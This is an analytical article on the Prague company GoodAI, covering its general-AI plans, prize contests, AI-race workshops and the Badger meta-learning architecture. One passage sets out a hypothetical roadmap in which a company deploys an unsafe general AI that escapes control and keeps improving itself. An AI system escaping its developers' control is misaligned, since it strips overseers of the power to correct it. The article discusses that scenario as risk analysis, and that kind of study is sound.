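# GoodAI: Marek Rosa's general AI research company in Prague

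## What is GoodAI, and how did it first plan to build general AI?

GoodAI is a research company in Prague. The Slovak game developer Marek Rosa started it in 2014 with about $10 million of his own money. It has aimed to build general artificial intelligence (general AI, or AGI), a system that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks a person can.

Nearly all AI systems in 2014 were narrow. Their developers picked one task, such as sorting photographs, trained a system for it and knew how to score the result. Rosa explained in *Marek Rosa*, an interview with the Prague AI network prg.ai, that the developer of a general system does not know what the task will be, so the system must adapt to whatever task it is given and prepare itself for tasks that resemble its old ones. The developer therefore has no obvious target to train towards. GoodAI's first approach to this problem was gradual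 learning, in which a system uses skills it has already learned to learn new ones faster, so that its abilities accumulate.

### From a game studio to an AI company

Rosa runs Keen Software House, the studio behind *Space Engineers*, a game in which players build ships and stations in space. The game's success let him pursue an older ambition, general AI, and in January 2014 he set up a team inside Keen to work only on that. He described the project publicly in April 2015, in *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*. By then the team had 15 computer scientists and engineers. Rosa thought human-level AI was ten or more years away, and expected to earn money by licensing "AI brains" for robots and software. He also planned to move the project into a separate company, because its link to a game studio might confuse business partners. On 7 July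 2015, in *Announcing GoodAI*, he introduced the new company as Keen's "sister company", with himself as chief executive of both.

GoodAI's founding money is well documented. The Next Web described the $10 million as Rosa's own, earned from selling games, and *With $10M invested, Space Engineers dev launches its own AI firm* (Wawro, 2015) put the investment at more than $10 million. Later funding is harder to trace. In August 2016, Rosa wrote in *GoodAI One Year Later* (Rosa, 2016) that the company was still self-funded, that he had kept adding money, and that he was prepared to hold at least $10 million in reserve. He did not say how much he had added or whether it came from Keen's profits. He also advertised a consulting arm, and GoodAI later joined VeriDream, a robotics consortium with EU funding, but he gave no figures for either. It is a fair guess that game sales kept funding GoodAI,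 but these sources don't confirm it.

The two companies kept their staff and budgets separate, at least at first. Rosa assured players in 2015 that Keen's teams had more money than they could spend in years, and Rosa (2016) wrote in *2015 Year in Review* that nobody from Keen had moved to GoodAI. The companies had the same chief executive and later also shared a building, the 17th-century Oranžérie in Prague. GoodAI reported that it opened in August 2020 after refurbishment.

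GoodAI stayed small. It grew from 10 to 30 researchers during 2015, while Keen had 40 people. Rosa still counted 30 in August 2016, although GoodAI's own timeline lists 20 researchers, scientists and programmers for that month. The Czech Technical University's AI institute put the company at over 30 scientists, engineers and consultants in *Tomáš Mikolov awarded GoodAI grant for exploring how novel behaviors arise* (2020), its announcement of a GoodAI research grant.

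Rosa became GoodAI's chief technology officer in 2015, so he led the research as well as the business. Olga Afanasjeva, a Charles University graduate with a background in arts and social sciences, is the chief operating officer and leads the company's daily work. Jan Feyereisl was a senior research scientist and wrote the company's founding research document with Rosa. GoodAI also listed him as executive director of the AI Roadmap Institute, which it set up to compare groups' plans for reaching general AI.

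Rosa told the Prague AI network prg.ai that he never considered basing GoodAI in another country. He thought an "AI winter", a slump in interest and funding, might be coming, but expected talented people and a solid plan to carry the work through it. The Czech Technical University, Charles University, the Czech Academy of Sciences and the city founded prg.ai some years later, in May 2019, with GoodAI among its supporters. According to GoodAI's *Launch of prg.ai* (2019), the network wanted to see 5,000 AI jobs in Prague within five years and 50 new AI start-ups a year. Marek Havrda, GoodAI's director of AI policy and social impacts, spoke at the launch. Much of prg.ai's programme concerned jobs, start-ups and investment, whereas Rosa wanted Czech researchers to do more fundamental work and take more risks.

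### Brain Simulator

GoodAI's first product was Brain Simulator, a tool for its own researchers that it also released free on the day of the company's public announcement. Users could build an AI system on screen by connecting ready-made modules for functions such as image recognition, working memory and prediction. This required no programming, but developers could also write new modules in code and share them.

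*Platform for Rapid Prototyping of AI Architectures*, a 2015 GoodAI conference paper by Hroššo, Knopp and colleagues, explains the design. Each module is a "node" that carries out one or more tasks and keeps its data in blocks of memory on the graphics card. When the user draws a line between two nodes, the output block of one becomes the input block of the other. A special "world" node supplies what the agent perceives and receives the agent's commands. While the system runs, the user can watch the contents of any block as numbers, colours or graphs, and adjust settings.

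The paper contains three demonstrations. In the first, a six-legged robot inside *Space Engineers* learned to walk towards a symbol. A hard-coded navigation program taught it by steering it to the symbol from different starting places. One network learned to match what the robot saw with a command such as "turn left", a second converted the command into a series of body positions, and a third calculated how fast to turn each joint to reach them.

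The second agent learned the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, from screen pixels and reward signals. It picked out objects on the screen, stored the last ten in a working memory and turned them into a vector x describing the state of the game. It also kept two accumulated vectors, g⁺ for states that had come with a reward and g⁻ for states that had come with a punishment, and scored each new state as

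q = g⁺·x − g⁻·x

The dot product measures how alike two vectors are, so q is high when the current situation resembles past successes and differs from past failures. After each move, the system checked whether q had risen, labelled the move correct or incorrect, and trained its action network on those labels.

In the third task, an agent in a flat maze had to turn on a light, but the switch was behind a locked door, and the switch for that door was behind another. Ordinary Q-learning, which spreads the value of a reward back to the situations that lead to it, is slow when the reward is that many steps away. GoodAI's agent therefore rewarded itself for any change it made in the maze, and built a separate Q-learning module for each thing it could change. When asked to turn on the light, it used the modules for the doors.

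Hroššo and colleagues claimed no theoretical novelty for this work and reported no game scores. They were presenting a tool, and the demonstrations are persuasive enough as a test of it, since separate people built the parts of the Breakout player and joined them without trouble just before a deadline. The demonstrations are much less significant as steps towards general AI. The researchers imagined the three systems as layers of one future mind but left joining them for later. In July 2015, Rosa had called the Breakout and maze agents "important milestones". By January 2016, he was calling them "warm-up tasks" unconnected to a new unified architecture, which the team was starting from scratch.

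Rosa had also promised that within months players would design brains for characters in Keen's games and train them by reward, punishment and example. This would give the researchers millions of teachers. GoodAI's *Brain Simulator 0.6.0* (2016) lists the changes in every release up to December 2016. These include Tetris and the code-breaking game Mastermind, but no link to either of Keen's games.

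### The 2016 framework

The new plan appeared in November 2016 in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016). The paper describes problem solving as a search through possible solutions, and intelligence as whatever finds the best available one with the least time and resources. Almost any interesting problem has far too many candidates to try in turn, so an intelligent agent acquires skills. The paper defines a skill broadly, as any assumption about a problem that narrows the search, diversifies it or points it towards more promising areas. Detecting an edge in an image and using language are both skills in this sense.

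On this view, the most valuable skill is the ability to acquire new skills by building on old ones. Programmers would hard-code a few such "intrinsic" skills and the system would learn the rest. For example, a newborn who had to get to the airport would have almost no chance of finding the way by trial and error, but a child who has learned to crawl, then walk, then open doors can combine those skills. Her parents did not need to know about the airport when they taught her to walk, and programmers using gradual learning likewise do not need to know the final task in advance.

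A hypothetical example shows how learning a simple skill first can shorten the search. An agent on a grid can step in four directions and must walk five steps to a key, then five to a door. If it knows nothing and gets a signal only at the end, it must search among 4¹⁰ sequences of moves, a little over a million. If a teacher first trains it to walk to an object it can see, it searches among 4⁵, or 1,024, sequences for a five-step route. Even if the teacher repeats the lesson in a hundred different rooms, the total is about 102,000 tries. The agent can then choose among objects instead of steps. With a key, a door and a lamp in the room, it has nine ordered pairs to try, including "key, then door". It can reuse the walking skill for every later errand in such rooms, so each one takes few tries.

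Somebody has to choose the lessons and their order, which Rosa and Feyereisl call guided learning. The order was to come from a roadmap, which in this sense is a partially ordered list of the abilities that a human-level system would need, with the sequence loosely modelled on Jean Piaget's stages of child development. It led through these stages:

- The system starts with intrinsic skills and nothing learned.
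- It copies simple general skills from a teacher, who corrects it with an error signal.
- It learns enough language to take instructions and feedback in words, and begins to explore for itself.
- It reaches human level and goes on improving itself.

The roadmap made some solved problems open again. A chess program that owes nothing to earlier, simpler skills would not count as progress.

Rosa and Feyereisl wanted a neural network that starts small and adds parts as tasks get harder, so that each lesson involves training only a few new connections. A conventional network has a fixed size, which its designer must guess in advance. Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere had already built a growing network in 1990. It added one hidden neuron at a time and froze the connections leading into the earlier ones, which protected what the network had already learned. In August 2016, GoodAI was still trying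 to produce its first prototypes.

Brain Simulator suited this plan badly because its original version could not change its memory layout during a run. GoodAI intended to replace it with Arnold Simulator, and Rosa (2016) published the source code on 21 November in *GoodAI Releases Arnold Simulator Alpha*. Arnold treats each element of a network as an independent "actor" that exchanges messages with the others. Actors can appear or vanish at any time, and the software moves them between computers to even out the load. GoodAI ran a preliminary check on ten computers with a total of 40 processor cores. Rosa hoped each machine would hold billions of connections, but he put the size of a connection at just under 200 bytes, so one billion would take up nearly 200 gigabytes. GoodAI's researchers had not yet begun to use the program. The product page, GoodAI's *Arnold simulator*, still offers only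 the alpha version.

GoodAI did turn the curriculum into working software, called School for AI. Rosa (2016) introduced it on 1 December in *GoodAI Releases School for AI* as a set of worlds inside Brain Simulator, two of them flat and one three-dimensional. Each learning task taught or tested one ability, such as detecting an object, classifying a colour or finding a path, and a series of tasks made up a curriculum. The School generated new rooms and measured the agent as it learned, rather than in a separate examination, so a fast learner could move on sooner. Rosa published it without results from any agent that had gone through it. It was the last numbered release of Brain Simulator on GoodAI's list, and the code last changed in April 2017, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

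Rosa and Feyereisl openly discussed what might go wrong. The central difficulty was transfer, because nobody knew in general what a system should carry over from an old skill to a new one, when it should do so, or how. They identified this problem, but their framework does not solve it. My grid example avoids it by assuming that the agent will recognise that the second errand calls for its walking skill.

 

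The order of lessons brings a second risk, which is that an agent may stick to the methods its teachers happened to show it, even if another would be quicker. A curriculum that needed constant supervision could also require more people than GoodAI had. The company had no formal measure of how hard a task was or how well skills were accumulating, so it could not yet calculate whether a given curriculum was worth the effort.

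Rosa and Feyereisl hoped to hand individual problems on the roadmap to outside researchers. The principle of gradual learning made this difficult, because each solution had to build on earlier skills, and an outsider might need GoodAI's current system even to begin. They proposed a competition instead, with a prize in the millions of dollars. The first stage would determine how to test for gradual learning, and the second would reward an agent that passed the test. GoodAI launched its version, the General AI Challenge, in February 2017.

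## What did GoodAI's prize contest and its work on the AI race produce?

GoodAI pledged $5 million in prizes for the General AI Challenge. Its published results account for $22,000 of that, over two rounds. Nobody passed the first round's test of gradual learning. Entrants in the second round proposed ways to make an AI race less dangerous. In such a race, developers competing to build powerful AI first may neglect safety or break agreements to stay ahead. The round drew 59 submissions, and the judges thought none of them was a complete solution.

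### Round one: a test of gradual learning

GoodAI skipped the preliminary stage that Rosa and Feyereisl had proposed and went straight to testing agents, with smaller prizes. Rosa opened the round on 15 February 2017 and offered $50,000, with $30,000 for the agents that passed the test in the fewest steps and $20,000 for the most promising designs on paper.

The test ran in CommAI-Env, software from Facebook's AI laboratory that teaches an agent by exchanging text with it. At each step in GoodAI's version, the environment sends the agent one byte (roughly one typed character) and a reward of 1, 0 or −1, and the agent sends one byte back. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017) explained in *General AI Challenge Round One* that the agent gets no signal when one task ends and another begins.

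One sample task in *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) reads "description: AB; verify: ABAB." The description stands for any string that repeats AB, so the right answer is "true". If the description is "AB and CF", the string must contain both pieces and nothing else. Someone who reads English can work this out quickly, but the agent has to learn from the rewards even that "verify" is a word and that a full stop ends a message. Baroni and colleagues suspected that the methods of the time would need an astronomical number of examples.

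GoodAI therefore put easier "micro-tasks" first. In the simplest, the agent only had to find the one character that earned a reward. The code that the General AI Challenge team released counted an attempt only after at least ten correct answers in a row within a time limit. A programmer commenting on Rosa's launch post tried the first task by hand, failed, and understood it only after reading the code. He predicted that nobody would write a program that solved everything. A GoodAI researcher replied that some of the company's human testers had also got stuck at the start, but that together they had solved every task.

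The final test used a secret curriculum so that nobody could win by programming in the answers to the public tasks. GoodAI also added a "scrambler" to favour general solutions and remove the advantage of human assumptions. The scrambler probably swapped familiar characters for others, so that "true" would no longer look like an English word and built-in knowledge of English would not help an agent.

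Feyereisl and colleagues also gave gradual learning a definition that they could measure. Let ϱ(α, T) be the number of steps that agent α needs to complete task T, and let α₁₂ be the same agent after it has learned tasks T₁ and T₂. The agent shows gradual learning on a third task if

ϱ(α₁₂, T₃) < ϱ(α, T₃)

An agent that needs 1,000 steps to learn the third task from scratch, but 300 after learning the other two, meets this condition. The agent must also remember earlier tasks, so after learning T₃ it may take at most c times as long to complete T₂ as it did before, where c is a constant for that agent. Feyereisl and colleagues acknowledged that meeting the first condition is evidence of gradual learning but doesn't prove it. An agent could learn faster because of one trick that works on every task, such as recognising the end of a message, without accumulating anything more.

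*Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that over 500 people from 56 countries registered. GoodAI received 13 submissions, eight of them with a working agent. The best agent solved nearly 25% of the tasks, but none finished the curriculum, so GoodAI did not award the main prize.

The jury for the design prize included Tomáš Mikolov, one of CommAI's creators. It found the four leading entries too close to separate and not yet convincing enough to win, so the finalists split the $7,000 second prize. They were Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut with a robotics company; Andrés del Campo Novales, a Microsoft engineer who worked on his entry in his spare time; Andreas Ipp, a physicist in Vienna; and Susumu Katayama, a Japanese researcher whose software writes programs from examples. Ipp received the most points and won a graphics card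 from Nvidia.

GoodAI's *Gradual learning* lists what the organisers would change:

- They would stop weak agents early, because some had spent the full 24 hours of computing time on the first task.
- They would allow only printable characters, since the full range of 256 byte values had caused needless technical trouble.
- They would give agents longer on each attempt, and consider a leaderboard to keep participants motivated.
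- They would drop the jury prize for technical rounds, having found it hard to judge designs from limited information.

These problems make the 25% difficult to interpret. Eight agents, at least one of them a spare-time project, failed a test that was partly about coping with an awkward interface and short time limits, so their failure is weak evidence about how hard gradual learning is. GoodAI kept the unsolved tasks secret for a second attempt in 2018.

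### The AI Roadmap Institute

GoodAI tried to organise research outside the company in two ways, through the contest and through the AI Roadmap Institute. Rosa and Feyereisl proposed the institute in 2016 in *Consolidating the Search for General AI*. Research groups described their plans in different terms, so the institute would translate them into a common format. It could then show where the plans agreed, where they diverged, and which steps nobody was working on.

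Rosa and Feyereisl briefly compared GoodAI's School for AI with CommAI-Env. Both taught through lessons of increasing difficulty, but the School placed its agent in a visual world, while CommAI-Env offered only messages from a teacher. They suspected that a language-only world would make it harder to judge which tasks were easy. A few months later, GoodAI chose a language-only world for round one. Rosa explained that people could easily see how one text task built on another, which would be much harder in a noisy computer game. Both points may be right, because a person can follow the order of the lessons without knowing how difficult each one is for a machine.

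Feyereisl and colleagues proposed a measure for that difficulty, borrowed from physics. For each task, one builds the smallest model that predicts the environment's responses as well as possible, then calculates the entropy of the model's states:

C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time the model spends in state i. A model that divides its time equally among four states has a complexity of 2 bits. The researchers drew such models for a few of the contest's tasks but left the calculations for later.

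GoodAI described the institute as independent, but Rosa founded it. GoodAI's staff list names Feyereisl as executive director of a team drawn largely from the company, with outside advisers such as the games researcher Julian Togelius. The institute doesn't seem to have produced the broad comparison of research plans its founders intended. GoodAI's *Proposals*, the list of its publications, has three items, two of them about the AI race.

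### From avoiding the race to managing it

The institute held its first workshop on the AI race in Prague on 29 May 2017. Six people took part, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) described two ways to chart what might happen. One is a timeline of successive situations, with the relevant people, actions and risks placed around each. The other is a branching diagram in which each point is a situation and each link is a decision by a company, a government or someone else.

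The workshop also considered how to plan without knowing when general AI would arrive. Participants used the example of a 25% chance that it would arrive within 15 years and a 75% chance that it would take between 15 and 400. They noted that premature forecasts can do damage, because people who have heard several false alarms may ignore a real one. They recommended starting cooperation on low-stakes matters so that rivals could build trust. They also suggested an anonymous "AI safety helpline" that would let developers get advice without revealing what they were building.

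A larger group met in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, among them Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership reported the discussion as a list of assumptions, each with alternatives. The main ones were these:

| Assumption | Counter-assumption |
|---|---|
| The current race is for better narrow AI, and no winner will take everything. | Developers are already racing towards general AI. |
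| A recognised winner-takes-all race to self-improving general AI will start at some point, "possibly 15 years" away. | Progress will stay gradual, or limited resources will prevent any one winner from taking everything. |
| Building general AI will take a large, well-funded project. | A small group could find the few key insights. |
| Self-improvement will bring steady or diminishing gains. | Past a certain point, it will accelerate into an "intelligence explosion". |

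The group attached no probabilities to these, so the list records disagreements and is not a forecast. The group concluded that trying to avoid the race might be a mistake, because competition can focus people's efforts and bring out better solutions. Participants also worried that alarm in the media would lead to excessive regulation. They preferred to manage the race so that coming second would be acceptable. One suggestion was for developers to agree on rules while imagining that somebody else would win. GoodAI renamed the contest's next round from "AI Race Avoidance" to "Solving the AI Race".

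In September 2018 the company published a full branching chart, which it explained in GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018). The chart follows an imaginary company called C1 through three scenarios. In one, C1 and its rivals race openly; in another, developers work on safety but keep most research private; in the last, narrow AI turns into general AI gradually. One path through the first scenario goes like this:

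1. C1 builds general AI while its rivals are still trying.
2. Anxious about its lead, C1 deploys the system before making sure it is safe.
3. C1 loses control of the system, which goes on improving itself, but slowly enough to leave people time to respond.
4. The system disrupts the economy, and the groups it harms demand action.
5. C1 and others form a safety consortium and develop ways to control the system.
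6. With the system under control, they can build a powerful and safe version openly.

The third step on this path, how quickly the system improves, is the decisive one. It is a fact about the technology that C1 would learn too late, though a chart of decisions makes it look like another choice. If the system improves too quickly, the same mistake by C1 leads to a future that people no longer control, possibly a fatal one. GoodAI concluded that developers should form a safety consortium before an accident forces them to. It added that finding the right incentives for this remained one of the biggest challenges.

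### Round two: solving the AI race

GoodAI had already asked the public for such incentives. Round two ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 and accepted policies, strategies, analyses and roadmaps. It attracted 194 registrations from 41 countries. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, the judges gave each entry between 0 and 3 points on five criteria:

- Impact was the entry's potential to improve humanity's chances of a good future.
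- Feasibility was how practical it would be to carry out.
- Acceptance was how likely the people involved were to agree to it.
- Integrity was how ethical and fair it was.
- Novelty was whether anyone had suggested it before.

The contest awarded six prizes totaling $15,000. Three entries won $3,000 each: one by Kesavan Athimoolam, one by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and one by Ehrik Aldana. Three runners-up won $2,000 each: David Klimek, Gordon Worley, and the pair Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho, who proposed a guild of AI engineers. GoodAI's *Round results* also lists Klimek among the top winners, but with Denkenberger's biography, which is clearly a mistake.

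Worley's proposal is precise enough to check. Worley, in *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, wanted AI developers to form a self-regulatory organisation, a voluntary body similar to the associations that set standards for doctors and engineers. He imagined two companies that each spend $1 trillion on general AI, for a market worth $4 trillion. A company that finishes first takes the whole market, and if they tie, they share it. Each can cooperate on safety or secretly race, with these profits for the company making the choice:

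| | The other cooperates | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1 trillion | −$1 trillion |
| **Race** | $3 trillion | $1 trillion |

Each company earns $2 trillion more by racing, whatever the other does, so both will race. Worley concluded that the organisation must impose penalties of more than $2 trillion on any company that races.

His arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that racers always get caught. If inspectors catch only half of them, the penalty has to exceed $4 trillion, which is more than the winner's entire profit. Companies also have no financial reason, on these figures, to set up the organisation, because two that both race make $1 trillion each, the same as they would make by cooperating. The benefit goes to everyone else, as a lower risk of disaster. Worley recognised that no single penalty was likely to be enough. He suggested combining fines with inspections,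 public pressure, shared discoveries and forced shutdowns, and thought governments and the United Nations might have to help.

Aldana's *A Theory of International AI Coordination* examined how the benefits and harms that countries perceive in AI affect their strategies. Worley's figures can be used to test the part about harm. Suppose each side believes that a race, by one side or both, will cost it *h* trillion dollars in damage. If the other side cooperates, racing earns 3 − *h* trillion dollars and cooperating earns 1 trillion, so cooperation is better when *h* is more than 2. If the other side races, the damage happens anyway, and racing is still $2 trillion better than cooperating. Shared fear can therefore sustain an agreement, but only if each side trusts the other to keep it. This supports the emphasis on trust at the Prague and Tokyo workshops. It also suggests that warning people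 about the danger would not be enough without some way to check what rivals are doing.

In August 2018, five of the prize winners discussed their ideas at the Human-Level AI conference in Prague, which GoodAI co-organised. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Irakli Beridze of the United Nations and Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the US military's research agency, joined them on the panel. Afanasjeva also contributed to a report on AGI coordination from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit. GoodAI expected the contest's next round to use concrete measures of success and test how robust the proposals were.

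*Round results* shows no such round and no second attempt at gradual learning. GoodAI did support the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 contest in which more than 60 entries faced tests adapted from research on animal intelligence. Two Cambridge institutions and Imperial College London organised it, and GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* gives no figure for the company's contribution. Rosa had said at the launch that he hoped to reach general AI before the money ran out, but the documented prizes total $22,000 ($7,000 from round one and $15,000 from round two), or 0.44% of the pledge.

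### Rosa's case for speed

Rosa wanted general AI soon because he thought it would speed up progress in every other field. In *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2017) argued that each day without it prolonged humanity's struggle with problems it might solve. In February 2017, a clock in GoodAI's office counting down to general AI showed 3,482 days, which would run out around the beginning of September 2026, although Rosa admitted he didn't know whether general AI would take three years or thirty.

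The same essay lists safety problems that Rosa considered unsolved, including how to keep an AI's values in line with people's and how to postpone or stop a system's self-improvement once it has begun. He hoped that a carefully designed curriculum would make an AI more predictable. But if nobody knows how to stop such a system, that is a reason to take longer before building one, and Rosa didn't explain why the benefits of speed outweighed it.

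In 2016 and 2017, Rosa gave GoodAI's mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. Chklovski (2018) described it in nearly the same terms in *The General AI Challenge*, while the race round was under way. On its home page, GoodAI now refers to "safe general artificial intelligence" but keeps the phrase "as fast as possible". In GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), Rosa remained against slowing down, dismissing calls to do so as silly, and thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone.

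GoodAI partly conceded that its own hurry to develop general AI could add to the race it warned about. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote that a race could develop whatever the motives of those involved. Their first example was a developer who wants AI "as fast as possible to help humanity", which is almost word for word GoodAI's own mission. Their answer was to be open about the company's plans and motives, build trust among developers and look for solutions in public. But GoodAI did not say in its workshop reports when it would slow down or stop.

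Another defence is that a team of 20 or 30 people could hardly force the pace of much larger laboratories. This holds only if general AI requires a huge project. GoodAI's own plan could succeed only if a small group could find the key insights, and in that case its hurry mattered.

The Tokyo group guessed that a winner-takes-all race would be widely recognised in "possibly 15 years", or about 2032. By late 2026, leading laboratories were proposing limits on their own pace. They had recognised the race years earlier than the group guessed, though none had won it outright.

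## How does the Badger architecture work, and what did it show?

Badger was GoodAI's own attempt at the problem that the entrants in its contest had failed to solve. A Badger agent consists of many small, identical decision-making units, called experts, which learn a new task by sending each other messages and updating their memories. GoodAI's agents learned to find hidden numbers this way, and handled more numbers at once than they had trained on. But in the experiments GoodAI described, no agent achieved the aim of gradual learning, which was to build new skills on old ones.

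### One policy, many memories

Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues presented the design in *BADGER* in December 2019. They named it after the honey badger, which they admired for solving problems far outside its usual surroundings. Every expert in an agent follows the same expert policy, usually a small neural network, which determines how it handles the information it receives. Each expert also has its own memory, so two experts with the same policy can behave differently.

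An ordinary neural network learns by changing its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. A Badger agent's weights stay fixed once training is over, and anything it learns from then on has to go into its experts' memories. Rosa and colleagues call this lifetime the inner loop. At each step, an expert observes something, reads its messages, updates its memory, sends new messages and may act. The paper explains this in words, which a simplified formula can summarise:

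(hᵢ′, mᵢ′, aᵢ) = F(hᵢ, oᵢ, Mᵢ; w)

F is the expert policy, with weights w. On the right, hᵢ is the memory of expert i, oᵢ is what it observes, and Mᵢ is the set of messages it has received. On the left, hᵢ′ is its updated memory, mᵢ′ is the message it sends, and aᵢ is its part in the agent's action. F and w have no index because they are the same for every expert. The experts can exchange messages several times before the agent acts.

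The outer loop is the training that finds w. It is a form of meta-learning, which means training a system so that it becomes better at learning. The agent lives through an inner loop on each of many tasks, and the training program then adjusts the weights so that the next agent will adapt faster. In the same simplified notation, the program tries to minimise

J(w) = the average of L(T, w) over all training tasks T

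Here L(T, w) is the loss, a measure of how badly an agent with weights w does on task T during its lifetime. One common way to reduce J is gradient descent, which repeats the step

w ← w − η∇J(w)

where ∇J(w) is the direction in which J rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. If the loss counts only the final result, an agent that starts badly but learns quickly can score well.

Rosa and colleagues gave all the experts the same policy because they hoped training would then produce general rules for working together. If each expert had its own policy, training could store the solutions to different tasks in different experts, but one small shared network can't hold them all.

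### The guessing game

In the main experiment, an agent had to find hidden numbers from feedback on how far off its guesses were. One version had three experts and three numbers, and only one of the experts received the error. Suppose, as an illustration, that the hidden numbers are 2, 5 and −1, that experts A, B and C guess one each, and that only A sees the error. If the error is the average of the squared differences, guesses of 0, 0 and 0 give (4 + 25 + 1) / 3 = 10. The experts could then try raising one guess at a time:

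| Step | A's guess | B's guess | C's guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 |

Raising a guess from 0 to 1 changes the error by (1 − 2t) / 3, where t is the hidden number. When B did this, the error fell from 10 to 7, a change of −3, so t must be 5. But B cannot work this out alone, because it never sees the change in error. A has to pass the information on, B has to remember what it guessed, and all three have to take turns. Training must find one set of rules that produces this behavior.

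GoodAI's agents found other strategies. When the loss counted only the last of 20 steps, the agent's guesses swung up and down until they hit the targets at step 20. When Rosa and colleagues rewarded speed instead, the agent headed for the targets as fast as it could and tried to stay there. The weights did not change during a game, so the agent improved within it by using messages and memories. This is good evidence that the basic mechanism works, but weaker evidence of learning to learn, because the outer loop may have installed a complete search routine that the inner loop only had to fill in with numbers. GoodAI's page about research grants still listed the question of how to prove that an agent learns a new task in the inner loop, and not "thanks to the outer loop".

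### More numbers, and where training got stuck

The three-expert agent had fixed connections. For a more flexible version, Rosa and colleagues used attention, a mechanism that lets each expert choose where to send information. Every hidden number had an address, and the experts sent their guesses to the addresses. Adding another number to the game only meant adding another address. Training went through three stages:

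1. The agent played with three numbers for 150,000 batches of games. The addresses changed only occasionally at first, and later in every game.
2. It played with six numbers for another 50,000 batches.
3. It played for 100,000 more with anything from three to six numbers and from five to 40 experts.

Rosa and colleagues then tested agents from each stage on up to ten numbers. The agent that had trained only on three did best on three, but on other quantities it still beat both chance and a player who guesses the average for every number. In the example above, that player would guess 2 each time and have an error of 6. The agent from the last stage did better across a range of sizes. Beyond six numbers, it fell increasingly short of the best possible result, but it did better than if it had ignored the extra numbers. A conventional network with three outputs could not have attempted the larger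 games at all, although these were bigger versions of the same task.

Training often got stuck with the agent guessing the average. This happened when Rosa and colleagues skipped the early games with slowly changing addresses, and the agent never learned to tell the outputs apart. If they only shortened that period, training could stall at a different point, with a loss of about 0.3 on three numbers.

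Šimánek (2020), in *Trainability of Badger*, blamed most of this on symmetry. GoodAI made the experts identical in the hope that this would make Badger general. Because the experts start out interchangeable, and getting one number right reduces the error as much as getting another right, the training program has no basis for choosing where to begin. Šimánek's agents first guessed zero for everything, then a single shared value, and only then learned the numbers one by one. On the example above, their error would be 10 and then 6 before they made real progress. They escaped these plateaus only when the experts became less alike.

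### Hopes and evidence

Rosa and colleagues expected a Badger agent to be able to add experts without retraining. Adding neurons to an ordinary trained network can disrupt it, but a Badger agent can copy an existing expert, which already has the right policy. In a task related to the guessing game, performance kept improving as the agent gained more experts than it had trained with. But in a later analysis, Šimánek found that each extra expert brought less new information and that, beyond a certain number, more experts only slowed training.

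Tests with simulated robots support part of the claim. In *Benefits of modular approach*, Vítků (2020) gave each segment of a robot arm its own expert. A shared policy trained on an arm with five segments could control arms of other sizes without retraining. But the experts in this test could not exchange messages or identify exactly which part of the arm they controlled, and on the original arm they did worse than either one large network or experts with separate policies. In a harder test with branching robots, neighbouring segments could communicate, and a policy trained on eight segments still performed reasonably well on 30. These tests show that a shared policy can control a larger body, but not that a larger agent can learn more.

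The researchers also predicted that Badger would cope with new kinds of learning. For instance, an agent trained to classify examples might later learn from rewards without having practised on such problems. They found one hint of this by accident, when they tried to train an agent to copy its inputs while also giving it a "hot or cold" signal. Instead of copying the inputs directly, the agent learned to search for the answer using the signal, a method that would work on other problems too. However, they did not report a test on an unfamiliar kind of learning.

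Rosa and his colleagues' most ambitious hope was recursive self-improvement, in which an agent improves its own way of learning and then uses the better method to improve again. The shared weights are only a small part of what a large agent can store, so its memories might hold new learning strategies as well as answers. The team had no evidence that this happened and listed it as a next step, along with gradual learning.

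They acknowledged these gaps. They had used toy tasks and at most about 100 experts, and they thought the policies were "most likely coding very task-specific properties" that would not work outside the training tasks. Sharing one policy was supposed to keep such properties out, so this weakens the argument for it.

The nested loops were another difficulty. If an agent lives for 20 steps and its experts exchange messages five times at each, the outer loop has to trace a mistake back through 100 exchanges before it can correct the weights. In an appendix of self-criticism, Rosa and colleagues estimated that the outer loop could multiply the cost of training by 100 to 1,000. They answered that even a thousandfold one-time cost would be worthwhile if it made everyone's later training 5% faster. On those figures, the savings would cover the cost after 20,000 ordinary training runs, if the policy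 was general enough for all of them. They also warned that separately trained policies might be impossible to merge, and that training might never find a proper expert policy.

### Seminars, grants and more Badgers

Despite the risk, Rosa (2019) said in *GoodAI*, his blog post announcing the architecture, that he was doubling the company's funding. GoodAI then sought outside help through its first Badger seminar in August 2020, which drew over 60 participants, including speakers from DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI (GoodAI, 2020). One of the questions, according to GoodAI's *Badger Seminar 2020*, was what minimal environment could teach an agent a general way of learning. Rosa and colleagues had left this open, although their whole plan depended on choosing the right training tasks.

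On the seminar's first day, GoodAI (2020) announced a $300,000 fund for research that could improve Badger. VentureBeat's *GoodAI aims to fund research on fundamental AI challenge* put the programme's total at over $650,000 for nine projects in 2021, all of it from Rosa. GoodAI's grants page later gave a total of $900,000, about 40 times the documented prizes from the General AI Challenge. By October 2024, the company had stopped offering new grants.

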